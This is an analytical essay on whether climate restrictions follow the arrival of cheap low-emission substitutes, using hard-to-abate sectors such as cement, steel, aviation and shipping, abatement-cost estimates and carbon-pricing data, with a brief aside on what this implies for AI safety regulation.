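# Hard-to-abate sectors as a test of whether restrictions follow cheap substitutes

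## The claim that restrictions follow cheap substitutes

Hard-to-abate sectors are the parts of the economy whose greenhouse gas emissions are costly or technically difficult to cut. Lists usually include steel, cement, chemicals, aviation, shipping and heavy trucking, and livestock farming poses a similar problem. A substitute here is a way of supplying the same good or service with far lower emissions. Electricity, the usual contrast, has such substitutes because wind, solar, hydropower and nuclear plants can supply the same current as a coal plant. Legal Planet's *Broadening the Scope of Climate Policy*, a post on an environmental-law blog, ranks electricity among the easier sectors to clean up for this reason.

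One account of climate policy holds that governments restrict a polluting activity only once a cheap substitute for it exists. If that is right, coal power came under strict rules because wind and solar became cheap, and cement makers and airlines will escape equally strict rules until they have cheap substitutes too. Hard-to-abate sectors can test this account, because strict rules on one of them would be evidence against it. Companies can stop many methane leaks from oil and gas operations at low cost, so these leaks allow the reverse test of whether governments restrict pollution that is cheap to prevent.

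The answer matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence, since many safety measures use AI developers' computing power, take time or weaken their market position. If legislators pass laws only when compliance is a small burden, the most useful work may be engineering that reduces the burden of safety. If they can act earlier and reduce the burden by doing so, waiting for the engineers wastes time. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, published an essay in 2026 whose author counted carbon prices among the worthwhile policies that the US federal government has not adopted, and asked whether AI policy would go the same way.

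### What counts as a restriction

A restriction is a binding rule that limits emissions or charges for them. The simplest is a carbon tax, where the state sets a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide and firms and households decide how much to emit at that price. Under a cap, the government fixes the total that a group of emitters may release, issues one allowance per tonne, and makes every emitter hand in allowances to match its emissions. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare allowances to firms that cannot, and this trading puts a price on emissions, as a tax does. The European Union has run such a system since 2005. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues explain in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) that the need for unanimous support from member states for EU taxes was decisive in the choice of a cap over a tax. A government may sell the allowances or give them away, and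 free allowances reduce what the firms that receive them have to pay.

A standard limits emissions per unit, for example per kilometre driven or per tonne of product. A mandate requires sellers or users to take a minimum share of the cleaner product. California's "renewable portfolio standard" is a mandate despite its name, because it requires utilities to buy a set share of renewable power. A ban, the limiting case, forbids the dirtier product entirely. Subsidies are not restrictions, because they pay people to choose the clean option and forbid nothing. The literature calls subsidies carrots and restrictions sticks.

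Most economists prefer carbon prices to other penalties on emissions. But at the end of 2020, only about 40 countries had a carbon tax or a national trading system, and about 85 percent of global emissions carried no explicit price, according to *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022).

### From a cheaper substitute to a stricter law

The chain starts when the price of a substitute falls, often because subsidies have created a market in which manufacturers can learn to cut costs. German solar power is the standard example. In 2000 it needed support of around 500 euros per megawatt-hour, and a German law was meant to lower that cost by giving the technology a protected niche.

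A cheaper substitute lowers the cost of a rule. A hypothetical plant might have an abatement cost, the extra cost of running cleanly, of 100 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Under a carbon price of 40 euros a tonne, the plant keeps polluting and pays the 40 euros, so its customers face higher prices and its emissions do not fall. If the abatement cost drops to 10 euros, the same carbon price makes the plant switch, at 10 euros a tonne. In general, under a carbon price p with an abatement cost a, the plant's burden per tonne is min(p, a), the smaller of the two. Under a ban, the plant cannot pay to keep polluting, so its burden is a. The fall from 100 to 10 euros saves the plant 30 euros a tonne under the carbon price and 90 under the ban, so a cheap substitute reduces the cost more when the rule is stricter.

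Without that saving, a national carbon price failed in the United States. The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 passed the House but did not pass the Senate. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll, 2025) attributes its defeat to senators of both parties who feared higher energy prices for their constituents. Fossil fuels still supply roughly 80 percent of US energy, so a carbon price makes driving, heating and cooling more expensive, and poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on these.

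The mechanism depends on who organises as well as on cost. Restrictions put concentrated costs on well-organised industries and spread their benefits over the whole world and later generations, so a coalition to block them forms more easily than one to pass them. A growing clean industry changes the balance, because turbine makers, solar installers and their investors stand to gain from a rule that hurts their competitors. Pahle and colleagues report that Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 was deliberately designed to steer its benefits to manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which were opposing it. As such firms multiply, opponents are no longer the only ones lobbying, legislators find a stricter rule less politically risky, and the rule in turn enlarges the clean industry. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes this loop as the "green spiral", a term from the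 political scientist Nina Kelsey.

Scholars use the term "policy sequencing" for deliberately adopting policies in this order. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, observe that most support for green industries came before direct carbon pricing, and that leaders such as California and the EU built interest groups and cut technology costs along the way. An earlier paper by Meckling and three other colleagues, quoted by E&E News, summarised the idea as "Carrots buy sticks." Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warn that subsidised firms can capture excess profits and that a country can lock itself into an expensive policy.

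Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) offer a more general model in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, and their 2017 working paper sets it out at length. The model has four barriers to strict policy: cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and free riding by other countries. Each barrier limits how strict a rule can be, and the tightest limit applies. A policy that eases that limit allows stricter rules, up to the next limit. Cheap substitutes ease the cost limit and may ease the distributional one. They do little for a country where the tightest limit comes from an untrusted regulator or from factories that would move abroad.

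So the sequencing scholars claim less than that restrictions wait for cheap substitutes. They recommend an order of policies and describe countries that followed it, but their evidence leaves open whether falling costs brought about the restrictions. Germany raised its 2020 target for the renewable share of electricity from 20 to 30 percent and then aimed for at least 80 percent by 2050, and Pahle and colleagues think it very likely that cheaper technology was essential to this. But a target for renewables does not by itself limit what a coal plant may emit. Germany also made its policy easier to accept by exempting more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power, from at least part of the surcharge that paid for the subsidies. Exemptions like these can win support for a policy even where cheaper technology has not.

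The best cross-country evidence has a similar gap, because it does not measure what substitutes cost. Linsenmeier and colleagues sorted the climate policies of the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters into eight types of instrument across six sectors, then counted how many of the 48 combinations each country had used. Carbon pricing came last or nearly last, on average 5 to 18 years after other instruments, and countries that had used more combinations tended to set higher carbon prices. Both findings fit sequencing well. However, the analysis leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark because their data were too thin. These countries were early pioneers of carbon pricing and so the most likely to break the pattern. More recent adopters seem to have priced carbon with fewer policies already in place, perhaps because abatement had become cheaper, though Linsenmeier and colleagues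 also suggest rising public support and imitation of other countries.

Even if subsidies make later penalties easier to pass, they may not reduce the size of the penalties needed. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated the US economy under policies that begin with subsidies and policies that begin with penalties, both reaching the same long-run decarbonisation. The subsidy-first path still needed penalties of similar size later, and subsidies alone did not cut emissions dramatically. The advantage of starting with subsidies would then have to be political, but a simulation of emissions and costs cannot show whether a legislature would later vote for the penalties.

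### The case that restriction comes first

Many economists and environmental lawyers would argue the reverse, that restrictions make substitutes cheap. A firm has little reason to develop a clean product while the dirty one is legal and carries no pollution charge, so on their view the rule creates a market for the substitute, and that market makes it cheap. Regulation that works this way is usually called technology-forcing. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, review a large body of evidence that the direction of innovation responds to economic and political incentives, and they treat politics and technology as influencing each other.

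The two sides argue most over the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration among other things, could destroy it, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. The early history supports the claim that restrictions follow cheap substitutes. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* recounts how the US Congress began with "nonessential" uses, which had readily available replacements, and put off restricting the uses that had none. DuPont, the largest producer, had identified a leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

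Evidence from after the Montreal Protocol supports the opposite view, that restrictions prompt the development of substitutes. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common account that CFC substitutes were already available. She compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. In the working-paper version, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400 percent after the signing, and scientific articles on them by 500 percent, relative to the comparison group. According to MIT Technology Review, DuPont said it spent $500 million on substitutes in the next few years.

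These findings conflict less than they seem to. A 1980 patent shows that a replacement existed, but not that anyone could make it at scale for an acceptable price. Dugoua's patent counts measure inventive effort, not prices. The record suggests that a known but undeveloped substitute was enough to get a treaty, and that the treaty then led to its development. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin on the first point: in the minds of many, "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation," which is a much weaker requirement than a cheap product.

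DuPont's conduct also weakens the link between restrictions and cheap substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company pursued its own economic interest in the negotiations, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and regulation opened the way to more profitable chemicals. To gain from such a rule, a firm has to own the replacement, but the replacement does not have to be cheap for everyone else.

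### Three predictions that can fail

The account makes a prediction about sectors, a prediction about timing and a prediction about survival.

Within one country, sectors with cheaper substitutes should face stricter restrictions. The prediction fails if governments burden airlines or cement makers as heavily as power companies, or if they leave alone a sector that could cut its emissions cheaply. But a correlation would not by itself show that cheap substitutes came first. Restrictions may also make substitutes cheaper, in which case the sectors that governments restricted years ago would have cheap substitutes today.

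The two views predict different timing. If restrictions follow cheap substitutes, rules should tighten after costs fall, and the claim fails where a strict rule came first and costs fell afterwards. The relevant date is when a credible rule is announced, which may be years before it takes effect, because firms start to look for alternatives when they see a rule coming. To credit an earlier policy, Pahle and colleagues require one to identify the barrier, show how the policy lowered it, and show that the stricter rule came about as a result, which takes more than a sequence of dates. They concede that this is very hard to do rigorously.

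Rules on sectors with cheap substitutes should also survive recessions, energy price shocks and changes of government better than rules on other sectors, which should more often be delayed, repealed or weakened by exemptions. California offers some support for this prediction. In 2010, its renewable energy companies and utilities helped defeat a ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed the state's greenhouse gas regulation. But in 2025 Congress cut back the clean energy subsidies it had passed three years earlier, even though solar and wind costs had long been falling. Subsidies are not restrictions, so the cuts do not refute the prediction, but they do show that clean industries can fail to protect even the subsidies they receive.

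### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that restrictions follow cheap substitutes may mean any of three things, and different evidence refutes each of them.

They may mean that strict restrictions require a cheap substitute. One clear case of a government adopting a strict and binding rule on a sector that had no cheap substitute at the time would refute this. A weak rule on a hard-to-abate sector proves little, because Pahle and colleagues themselves think that cost may not be a decisive barrier to early and modest climate policy. Defenders of the claim could answer any counterexample by saying that legislators expected a cheap substitute to arrive. That reply should count only if cost forecasts from the time support it, and it changes the claim to say that a cheap substitute must be expected, not already available.

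The claim may mean that making a clean substitute cheap is enough to bring about restrictions. This hopeful version is behind the advice to work on costs and let politics follow. A sector that has had a cheap remedy for years and still escapes strict rules refutes it. How many years are enough is a judgement, but the lags of 5 to 18 years between other policies and carbon pricing give a rough idea. A substitute so cheap that it replaces the polluting option without any law is a separate matter, since there would be little left to restrict.

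Or they may mean only that cheap substitutes make restriction likelier, stricter or more durable. No single sector can refute that. Evidence against it would have to show that sectors with cheap substitutes and sectors with expensive ones face similar rules after accounting for other influences, such as exposure to foreign competition and the political strength of incumbents. Denmark's fossil fuel industry, for example, was historically weak, so its wind industry grew without strong domestic opposition, and a comparison that looked only at costs would attribute some of the effect of that weakness to the cost of turbines. With fewer than a dozen sectors to compare, a handful of cases can refute the claims that cheap substitutes are necessary or sufficient, but the evidence can only slightly strengthen or weaken the claim that they help.

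## How to tell which sectors lack a cheap substitute

Anyone testing whether restrictions follow cheap substitutes has to sort sectors by cost before looking at their laws. The usual yardstick is the abatement cost, which for a product works out as:

abatement cost = (clean price − conventional price) ÷ (conventional emissions − clean emissions)

Suppose a tonne of conventional steel costs $600 and releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a tonne of clean steel costs $720 and releases none. The buyer pays $120 more to avoid two tonnes, so the abatement cost is $60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. These figures are close to those in *Mission Possible* (2018), in which the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of business, finance and civil society leaders, expected clean steel to cost about $120 a tonne, or 20 percent, more than conventional steel.

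The emissions avoided matter as much as the price. Müller, Plesch and Scheelhaase (2026), in *Climate Mitigation Strategies for Aviation*, apply the formula to sustainable aviation fuel, which producers make from wastes, biomass, or hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of jet fuel releases 3.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If an alternative costs $1,000 a tonne more and cuts emissions over its whole life by 80 percent, the abatement cost is about $400 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. If it cuts them by only 40 percent, the abatement cost is nearly $800. Fuels from rapeseed and palm oil have high abatement costs mainly because they cut emissions by less.

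The abatement cost is negative when a measure saves money. Müller and colleagues cite estimates as low as −$134 a tonne for airline measures such as taxiing on one engine. For methane, the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent also depends on the time period used, because a tonne of methane warms the planet roughly 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century and roughly 80 times as much over twenty years. Plugging a leak for $600 per tonne of methane therefore costs $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent using the century figure and $7.50 using the twenty-year figure.

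### Recent estimates

Published estimates of abatement costs cover different things. Müller and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Centre, collected older studies of several sectors and converted their costs to 2025 dollars. ACER's *Levelised cost of carbon capture for various subsectors across various sources* (2026), a dataset from the agency of EU energy regulators, covers only carbon capture, in which a plant separates carbon dioxide from its exhaust for storage. Abu Ali and Butterworth, of the consultancy CRU, modelled the carbon price that would make dry bulk ships switch fuel or technology at 2030 costs. *Guidelines for Decarbonizing Industry in Time to Meet Global Climate Goals* (Bataille, Stiebert and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the first few near-zero-emission plants in heavy industry would cost.

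| Sector | What the estimate covers | Cost per tonne of CO2 equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | Clean generation, pooled with home energy efficiency | −$816 to $58 | Müller and colleagues |
| Coal power | Carbon capture in the energy sector | €45 to €213 | ACER |
| Cement | Carbon capture | €54 to €142 | ACER |
| Steel | Carbon capture | €28 to €130 | ACER |
| Cement and steel | Operational improvements, hydrogen and other fuels, pooled | $41 to $347 | Müller and colleagues |
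| Heavy industry | First near-zero plants | $100 to $400 | Bataille and colleagues |
| Aviation | Average across measures | About $276 | Müller and colleagues |
| Shipping | Operational measures and new fuels | −$138 to $459 | Müller and colleagues |
| Shipping | Fuel switching and capture, dry bulk ships | $280 to $1,200 | Abu Ali and Butterworth |
| Livestock methane | Farm measures of all kinds | Over 60% of options below zero, no separate range for digestion | Müller and colleagues |
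| Oil and gas methane | Not part of these comparisons | None | |

The livestock entry is much less encouraging than it looks because most of the farm measures that save money produce energy from biomass, so we can learn little from them about the methane that cattle belch. For oil and gas, the numerator of the formula is the cost of finding and fixing a leak minus the value of the gas the company can then sell, so the cost can fall below zero.

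The range for power is too wide to use, since it mixes wind farms with home insulation. *Sustaining the Global Energy Transition* (Karplus, 2025) gives better evidence, reporting that 91 percent of the large renewable plants commissioned in 2024 supplied power more cheaply than the cheapest fossil alternative. That figure leaves out the cost of fitting variable power into a grid, such as backup capacity, which can reach 25 to 35 euros per megawatt-hour where wind supplies 30 to 40 percent of the electricity. A coal plant emits very roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so even if wind had no price advantage, the integration cost would be about 25 to 35 euros per tonne avoided. An old coal plant that is already paid for is harder to undercut, because it has to recover only its fuel and running costs.

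In two of the three sources behind ACER's figures for these sectors, carbon capture costs more in the energy sector than in cement or steel. In the third, it costs slightly less in the energy sector than in cement. Coal power would therefore also be a hard-to-abate sector if capture were the only way to cut its emissions, and only substitutes such as wind and solar keep it out of that category.

An abatement cost also depends on how much of a sector's emissions is removed. Müller and colleagues estimate that sailing more slowly costs $55 a tonne and that better voyage planning saves $138 a tonne, but neither brings a ship's emissions close to zero. The cost of removing most of a sector's emissions is the relevant one for testing whether restrictions need a cheap substitute. The cheaper measures matter for judging weaker rules, since a government could require such measures in almost any sector.

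The cost per tonne also differs from the burden that a company or a voter feels. The Energy Transitions Commission estimated that clean cement would cost about $100 a tonne more, doubling its price but adding about 3 percent to the price of a house. Åhman, in *Unlocking the "Hard to Abate" Sectors*, similarly expects cement with carbon capture to cost 70 to 100 percent more, and the final building or car at most 1 to 2 percent more. A cement maker that can't pass the cost on therefore has a strong reason to fight a rule that a home buyer would barely notice.

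### What moves the ranking

Most clean processes replace fossil fuel with electricity, or with hydrogen made from electricity, so their cost depends heavily on the power price. The Energy Transitions Commission calculated that cutting the price of clean electricity from $40 to $20 per megawatt-hour would reduce the cost of decarbonising heavy industry by 25 percent. In shipping, ammonia and methanol made from clean hydrogen are the most expensive options in Abu Ali and Butterworth's range and onboard carbon capture is the least expensive, so cheap hydrogen could change which option a shipowner prefers.

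Clean plants also tend to need more money upfront, which makes them sensitive to interest rates. A capture plant that costs 1 billion euros and avoids a million tonnes of CO2 a year for twenty years would need annual repayments of about 80 million euros at 5 percent interest, or 80 euros per tonne. At 10 percent, repayments would be about 117 euros per tonne. Both figures exclude running costs. In *Five ways to push progress on the industrial energy transition*, a World Economic Forum article, Wagner and Rabley call financing conditions a primary reason that projects in many markets never reach a final investment decision.

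Location can matter more than the choice of technology. Müller and colleagues report that stringing overhead wires across the whole US rail network, where distances are long, would cost $455 to $728 a tonne, while battery trains would cost only $38 to $134. Bataille and colleagues suggest that South Africa or Brazil might make clean iron more cheaply than richer countries because they have good conditions for renewable power. Plant age also matters. According to Åhman, heavy industry makes major reinvestments only every 15 to 25 years, and a company that has to switch in between writes off working equipment.

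Scale is the hardest factor to forecast. Bataille and colleagues expect costs to fall as companies build more plants, with clean steel close to the price of ordinary steel by mid-century. In their model, low-temperature heat from electric equipment eventually costs less than heat from fossil fuel, but most other products still cost 3 to 23 percent more, and clean lime costs 83 percent more. They call these estimates conservative and note that the costs of solar panels and batteries fell faster. But Hörbe Emanuelsson, in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, argues that carbon capture at cement works and hydrogen-based ironmaking depend heavily on the site, which limits learning from one project to the next. Engineers have to fit a capture unit to a particular kiln and connect it to a storage network, whereas a factory can make millions of identical solar panels. I expect this to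 keep clean cement expensive for longer than clean steel.

### Why some emissions are physically hard to remove

Cement is the clearest case. Its main ingredient is clinker, which manufacturers make by heating limestone until it splits into lime and carbon dioxide. A hundred tonnes of pure limestone yield 56 tonnes of lime and 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These process emissions account for more than half of the cement industry's total. Running the kiln on clean electricity would not reduce them, so to cut them, a cement maker has to capture the carbon dioxide, use less clinker or find a different chemistry.

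Steel poses a different problem because iron ore is iron bound to oxygen. A blast furnace uses coke, a fuel made from coal, both for heat and to remove the oxygen, and the carbon in the coke leaves as carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, producing water vapour instead, but clean hydrogen costs more than coke. Scrap steel avoids the problem because its oxygen has already been removed, so an electric furnace only has to melt it.

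The obstacle for planes and ships is carrying enough energy. Jet fuel holds roughly forty times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion battery. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, but not by enough to close the gap on a long flight, because the plane must lift its own energy supply. Adair Turner, who co-wrote *Mission Possible*, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2018 that long-distance aviation will need liquid fuel for many decades and that clean versions will probably always cost more than oil. Ships can bear more weight, but large batteries or bulky fuels take up cargo space.

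Cattle and sheep digest grass with the help of microbes in the rumen, the largest chamber of the stomach. Some of these microbes turn hydrogen and carbon dioxide from the fermenting feed into methane, which the animal belches out. Feed additives can suppress some of this methane, but a farmer can't filter it at an exhaust pipe or avoid it by switching fuels. By contrast, a company can stop methane leaking from a gas well by repairing a valve or a seal.

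### From "harder to abate" to "hard to abate"

Physical obstacles like these explain why a sector might be difficult to decarbonize, but they don't settle which sectors belong in the category. Turner had already used the term "harder-to-abate" in his 2018 essay when the Energy Transitions Commission gave it wide exposure that November. *How We Can Avoid Climate Catastrophe*, an excerpt from the Commission's report published by Turner, describes these as sectors that "we have labelled" harder to abate and criticizes many national climate plans for paying them little attention. The Commission counted cement, steel, plastics, trucking, shipping and aviation, which together produced about 30 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions. It argued that all six could reach net zero by mid-century at a cost of less than 0.5 percent of global GDP. "Harder" meant harder than electricity, and the Commission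 used the term to call for action.

Later lists vary in length. The World Economic Forum's *Cross-sector findings* (2024) covers eight sectors with around 40 percent of direct emissions: steel, cement, aluminium, primary chemicals, oil and gas, aviation, shipping and trucking. The research institute Climate Analytics includes fertilisers and petrochemicals but not trucking, and its set produces 21 to 25 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. No cost threshold explains which sectors the lists include. The Commission included trucks although it expected them to have no extra cost per tonne apart from large infrastructure spending, and the Forum includes oil and gas although companies can stop many methane leaks cheaply.

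Hare, Grant and Bowen (2025), in *NOT so hard to abate*, written for Climate Analytics, argue that companies and friendly governments use the label "hard to abate" to delay cuts, or to justify relying on offsets and on carbon capture that hardly anyone has built. They point to measures already available. Steelmakers can melt more scrap in electric furnaces, although blast furnaces still make about 72 percent of the world's steel. Cement makers can replace some clinker with other materials, and builders can use less steel and cement, since designers often specify more steel than a structure needs. For cement, Hare and colleagues cite work in which such measures cut emissions from 2018 levels by about 40 percent by the mid-2030s and 72 percent by 2050, without capture equipment at the plants.

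Industry replies that the power sector had advantages that factories lack. The European Round Table for Industry (ERT 2026), which lobbies for large companies, credits the fall in power emissions to a reliable carbon price, public subsidies, competitive clean technologies and utilities' ability to pass on their costs. It argues that energy-intensive manufacturers face higher abatement costs and often depend on untested technologies and missing infrastructure. ERT has an interest in saying this, but Bataille and colleagues, who want much stricter policy, agree on the main technical point. They say that ironmaking and clinker production still lack clean options that are widely available at normal plant size, and they regard recycling and clinker replacement as cheaper partial measures.

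The supply of scrap is limited too, because steelmakers can only melt what people have thrown away. The Energy Transitions Commission estimated that better recycling and reuse could cut the production of new steel by 37 percent against business as usual, which leaves well over half of it. Hare and colleagues accept that steel will probably take longer to clean up than power. When they call zero-emission steelmaking commercially available, they mean that the technology exists at that scale and needs policy support to spread, whereas a steelmaker usually wants to know whether it can buy a plant and still sell steel at a profit.

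The two sides are mostly arguing about different portions of industrial emissions. Wagner and Rabley say that mature solutions could remove roughly half of these emissions and that the rest needs more innovation, policy support and infrastructure. The label "hard to abate" is fair for that remaining half, but it is an excuse when a company applies it to all emissions. So a government that does not require even the available measures cannot claim that it has no affordable option, and something else, such as lobbying or fear of foreign competition, must explain its inaction.

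### Leaving the category, and the danger of circular reasoning

Karplus writes that cheaper electric cars have largely changed the perception that light vehicles are hard to decarbonise. The real price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 97 percent since 1991, and sales of new electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from 3 million in 2020 to 17.3 million in 2024. Trucking is further behind. In 2018 the Commission forecast that electric trucks would compete with diesel during the 2020s. Climate Analytics leaves trucks off its list of hard-to-abate sectors, but Wagner and Rabley still include them. Müller and colleagues' cost range for road transport, from −$302 to $287 a tonne, covers cars, buses and heavy trucks together, so it doesn't show whether long-distance trucks are still hard to abate.

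Solar power made the largest move on the curves that economists use to rank ways of cutting carbon by cost. Turner recalls that solar panels were among the most expensive options ten years before his essay and among the cheapest by 2018. He credits decades of public research funding and large subsidies, particularly in Germany. Solar would have belonged on a list of hard-to-abate technologies drawn up in 2008.

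This history complicates the test because policy can itself lower the cost of a substitute. Suppose two sectors each face an abatement cost of $300 in 2000. The government subsidises clean production in one and tightens the rules there every few years, and by 2026 the cost has fallen to $20. It leaves the other alone, and the cost stays at $300. A researcher who compares costs and laws in 2026 will find strict rules where substitutes are cheap and lax rules where they are expensive, as the account predicts, even though policy caused the difference in cost.

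Something like this may have happened to heavy industry. Åhman writes that governments in places such as the EU exempted energy-intensive industries from most of the costs of climate policy, for fear that production would move abroad. These sectors were "left for later" while countries concentrated on power, housing and transport. If so, clean steel and cement are expensive today partly because producers had little reason to develop them. With stronger policy, limestone would still have released its carbon dioxide, but companies might have built more capture plants and learned to build them for less.

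A carbon charge can distort the cost measure more directly. Fastmarkets' *Inside the cost dynamics of European green steel production* forecasts that the cost gap between green and conventional steel in Europe will narrow from 41 to 7 percent by 2035. Excluding regulatory costs, it forecasts that hydrogen-based production will cost about the same as now and blast furnace production will cost 11 percent more. Those changes alone would narrow the gap only to about 27 percent, so the emissions trading rules have to account for most of the remaining reduction. Treating the 7 percent gap as evidence that a cheap substitute led to the restriction would therefore be circular, because the restriction itself causes much of the narrowing.

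Cost estimates should exclude carbon charges and subsidies, and should date from before the rule in question. Physical features such as the chemistry of limestone can be used to predict which sectors will be expensive to decarbonize, because no law can change them. Small countries that import solar panels or electric cars provide another check, since they benefit from price falls that German subsidies or Chinese factories brought about. If such a country tightens its rules after the technology gets cheaper, its own earlier rules are unlikely to have caused the price drop.

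Old forecasts are also worth keeping because legislators act on the costs they expect. In 2018 the Commission estimated abatement costs of $115 to $230 a tonne for aviation and $150 to $350 for shipping, and thought they could fall with scale. The 2026 estimates are higher, at about $276 for aviation and $280 to $1,200 for dry bulk ships, although inflation and different assumptions explain part of the increase. A legislator who voted for a clean-fuel rule soon after 2018 could therefore have expected a cheaper substitute than airlines and shipowners can buy now.

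## How to measure how strictly a sector is restricted

Counting laws is the easiest way to measure how strictly governments restrict a sector, but it gives a ban and a reporting duty the same weight. A high count can also accompany weak control. Altiorem's *Oxford climate policy monitor* (2025), an online library's summary of a University of Oxford survey, lists 108 methane policies in 32 jurisdictions, but most of them address fossil fuels, implementation is weak, and farm methane, the largest source, remains under-regulated. The survey itself, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Climate Policy Monitor 2025 Annual Review* (2025), therefore rates each rule on its ambition, how mandatory and well enforced it is, how far officials have put it into practice, and how much of the economy it covers.

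The share of emissions under a carbon price can also overstate how strictly a sector is restricted. China extended its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. According to *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025), by the French climate economics institute I4CE, this raised the share of global emissions under a carbon price from 24 to 28 percent. The share subject to an effective price, after subtracting exemptions, tax reductions and free allowances, stayed at 6 percent.

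National targets are also a poor guide to how strictly a sector is restricted. Bataille and colleagues calculated how fast industrial emissions would have to fall to meet each country's stated goals, and found that South Korea and South Africa would need fast cuts. They warn that these rates show how far a country is from its goals, and that both countries' current efforts are too weak for the Paris Agreement.

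### What to measure instead

A better measure multiplies the carbon price per tonne by the share of the sector's emissions it covers. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025) combines allowance prices, carbon taxes and fuel taxes in 79 countries. In 2023, American power plants in emissions trading systems faced an average price of 21 euros a tonne, but these systems covered only 11 percent of the power sector's emissions. Averaged over all the sector's emissions, the price was about 2 euros a tonne.

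The strictness of a mandate depends on the required share of clean product and the penalty, rather than on a price. Suppose a law requires 5 percent of jet fuel to be clean, and clean fuel costs $1,000 a tonne more, as in the earlier example where abatement cost about $400 per tonne of CO2. Spread over all the fuel the supplier sells, the extra cost is $50 per tonne of fuel, or about $16 per tonne of CO2 emitted. If the penalty is only $500 per missing tonne of clean fuel, and paying it ends the obligation, the supplier will pay it and sell ordinary fuel. The mandate then works as a charge of about $8 per tonne of CO2 and replaces no fuel. It is weaker still if the regulator rarely collects the penalty.

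A rule also has to be in force to count. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025. According to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, this was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20 percent that year. Two months later, the Dutch parliament voted to abolish the national carbon levy. The OECD's 2023 figures include both charges, so anyone using them today would overstate how strictly Canada and the Netherlands restrict emissions.

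### The price of one more tonne and the average price

The marginal price is what a firm pays to emit one more tonne. The average price is the firm's whole carbon bill divided by its emissions. If the firm has to buy every allowance, the two are equal, but free allowances lower the average:

average price = allowance price × (1 − free allowances ÷ emissions)

A cement plant that emits a million tonnes a year and receives 800,000 free allowances must buy the other 200,000. At 80 euros each, they cost 16 million euros, an average of 16 euros per tonne emitted. The plant's marginal price is still 80 euros, because each extra tonne requires another allowance and each tonne avoided leaves one to sell. Even a plant that receives every allowance it needs gives up 80 euros of income for each tonne it emits.

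Free allowances can also turn a restriction into a source of profit for a sector with a cheap substitute, while a sector without one still pays. Let p be the carbon price and a the abatement cost per tonne. Without free allowances, a plant's burden per tonne of original emissions is min(p, a), the smaller of the two. If the government gives the plant free allowances for a share f of its original emissions, and lets it keep them after it cuts emissions, the burden falls to min(p, a) − f × p. With a carbon price of 80 euros and 80 percent free allowances, a plant that can run cleanly for 30 euros a tonne sells allowances worth 64 euros and gains 34. A plant with an abatement cost of 100 euros keeps polluting and pays 16.

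Many governments tie free allowances to output, which keeps the incentive to produce more cleanly but weakens the incentive to use less of the product. Suppose making a tonne of cement releases 0.6 tonnes of CO2 and earns the plant 0.5 free allowances. At 80 euros an allowance, another tonne of cement adds 8 euros to the plant's carbon costs, instead of the 48 it would add without free allowances. The price of cement barely rises, so builders have little reason to use less of it. If the government ties the allowances to clinker instead, a cement maker that replaces some of its clinker also loses allowances. Using less cement and replacing clinker are two of the cheaper ways to cut cement emissions, and tying allowances to output can discourage both. The OECD reports that governments are moving from fixed caps towards targets for emissions per unit of output, which have the same weakness.

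The marginal price measures how much a firm gains by running an existing plant more cleanly. The average price measures how much the government has made the industry pay, and the OECD also treats it as the better guide to the incentive for long-term investment. The average price is the fairer measure of restriction here because the account being tested concerns the burdens legislators are willing to impose.

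*Mind the Emission Gap*, a study of firms in the EU trading system, offers some evidence that firms respond to this burden. It measures stringency as the expected gap between a firm's emissions and its allowances, multiplied by the allowance price and divided by the firm's sales. It finds that stringency measured this way strongly influences how much firms cut their emissions. Dividing by sales matters because a carbon bill that is trivial for a machine maker can ruin a cement maker.

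### Electricity, industry, transport and agriculture

The OECD's 2023 figures are the most detailed comparison across sectors. The prices below include fuel taxes and are averaged over all of a sector's CO2 from fuel, whether or not it is priced. The EU columns leave out Germany and Austria, which the OECD lists separately.

| Sector | Share of emissions with any price, 79 countries | EU marginal price | EU average price | China marginal price | China average price |
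|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 77% | €84 | €82 | €8 | €0.01 |
| Industry | 29% | €65 | €22 | €2 | €1 |
| Road transport | 94% | €207 | €207 | €79 | €79 |
| Domestic flights and shipping, rail, pipelines | 56% | €41 | €31 | €33 | €32 |
| Farm methane and nitrous oxide | 0% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

European industry looks almost as strictly regulated as electricity when measured by marginal price, but it pays an average price about a quarter as high. We would expect this if governments charge sectors with cheap substitutes more. But China's power companies also had access to cheap wind and solar, and they paid an average price of almost nothing.

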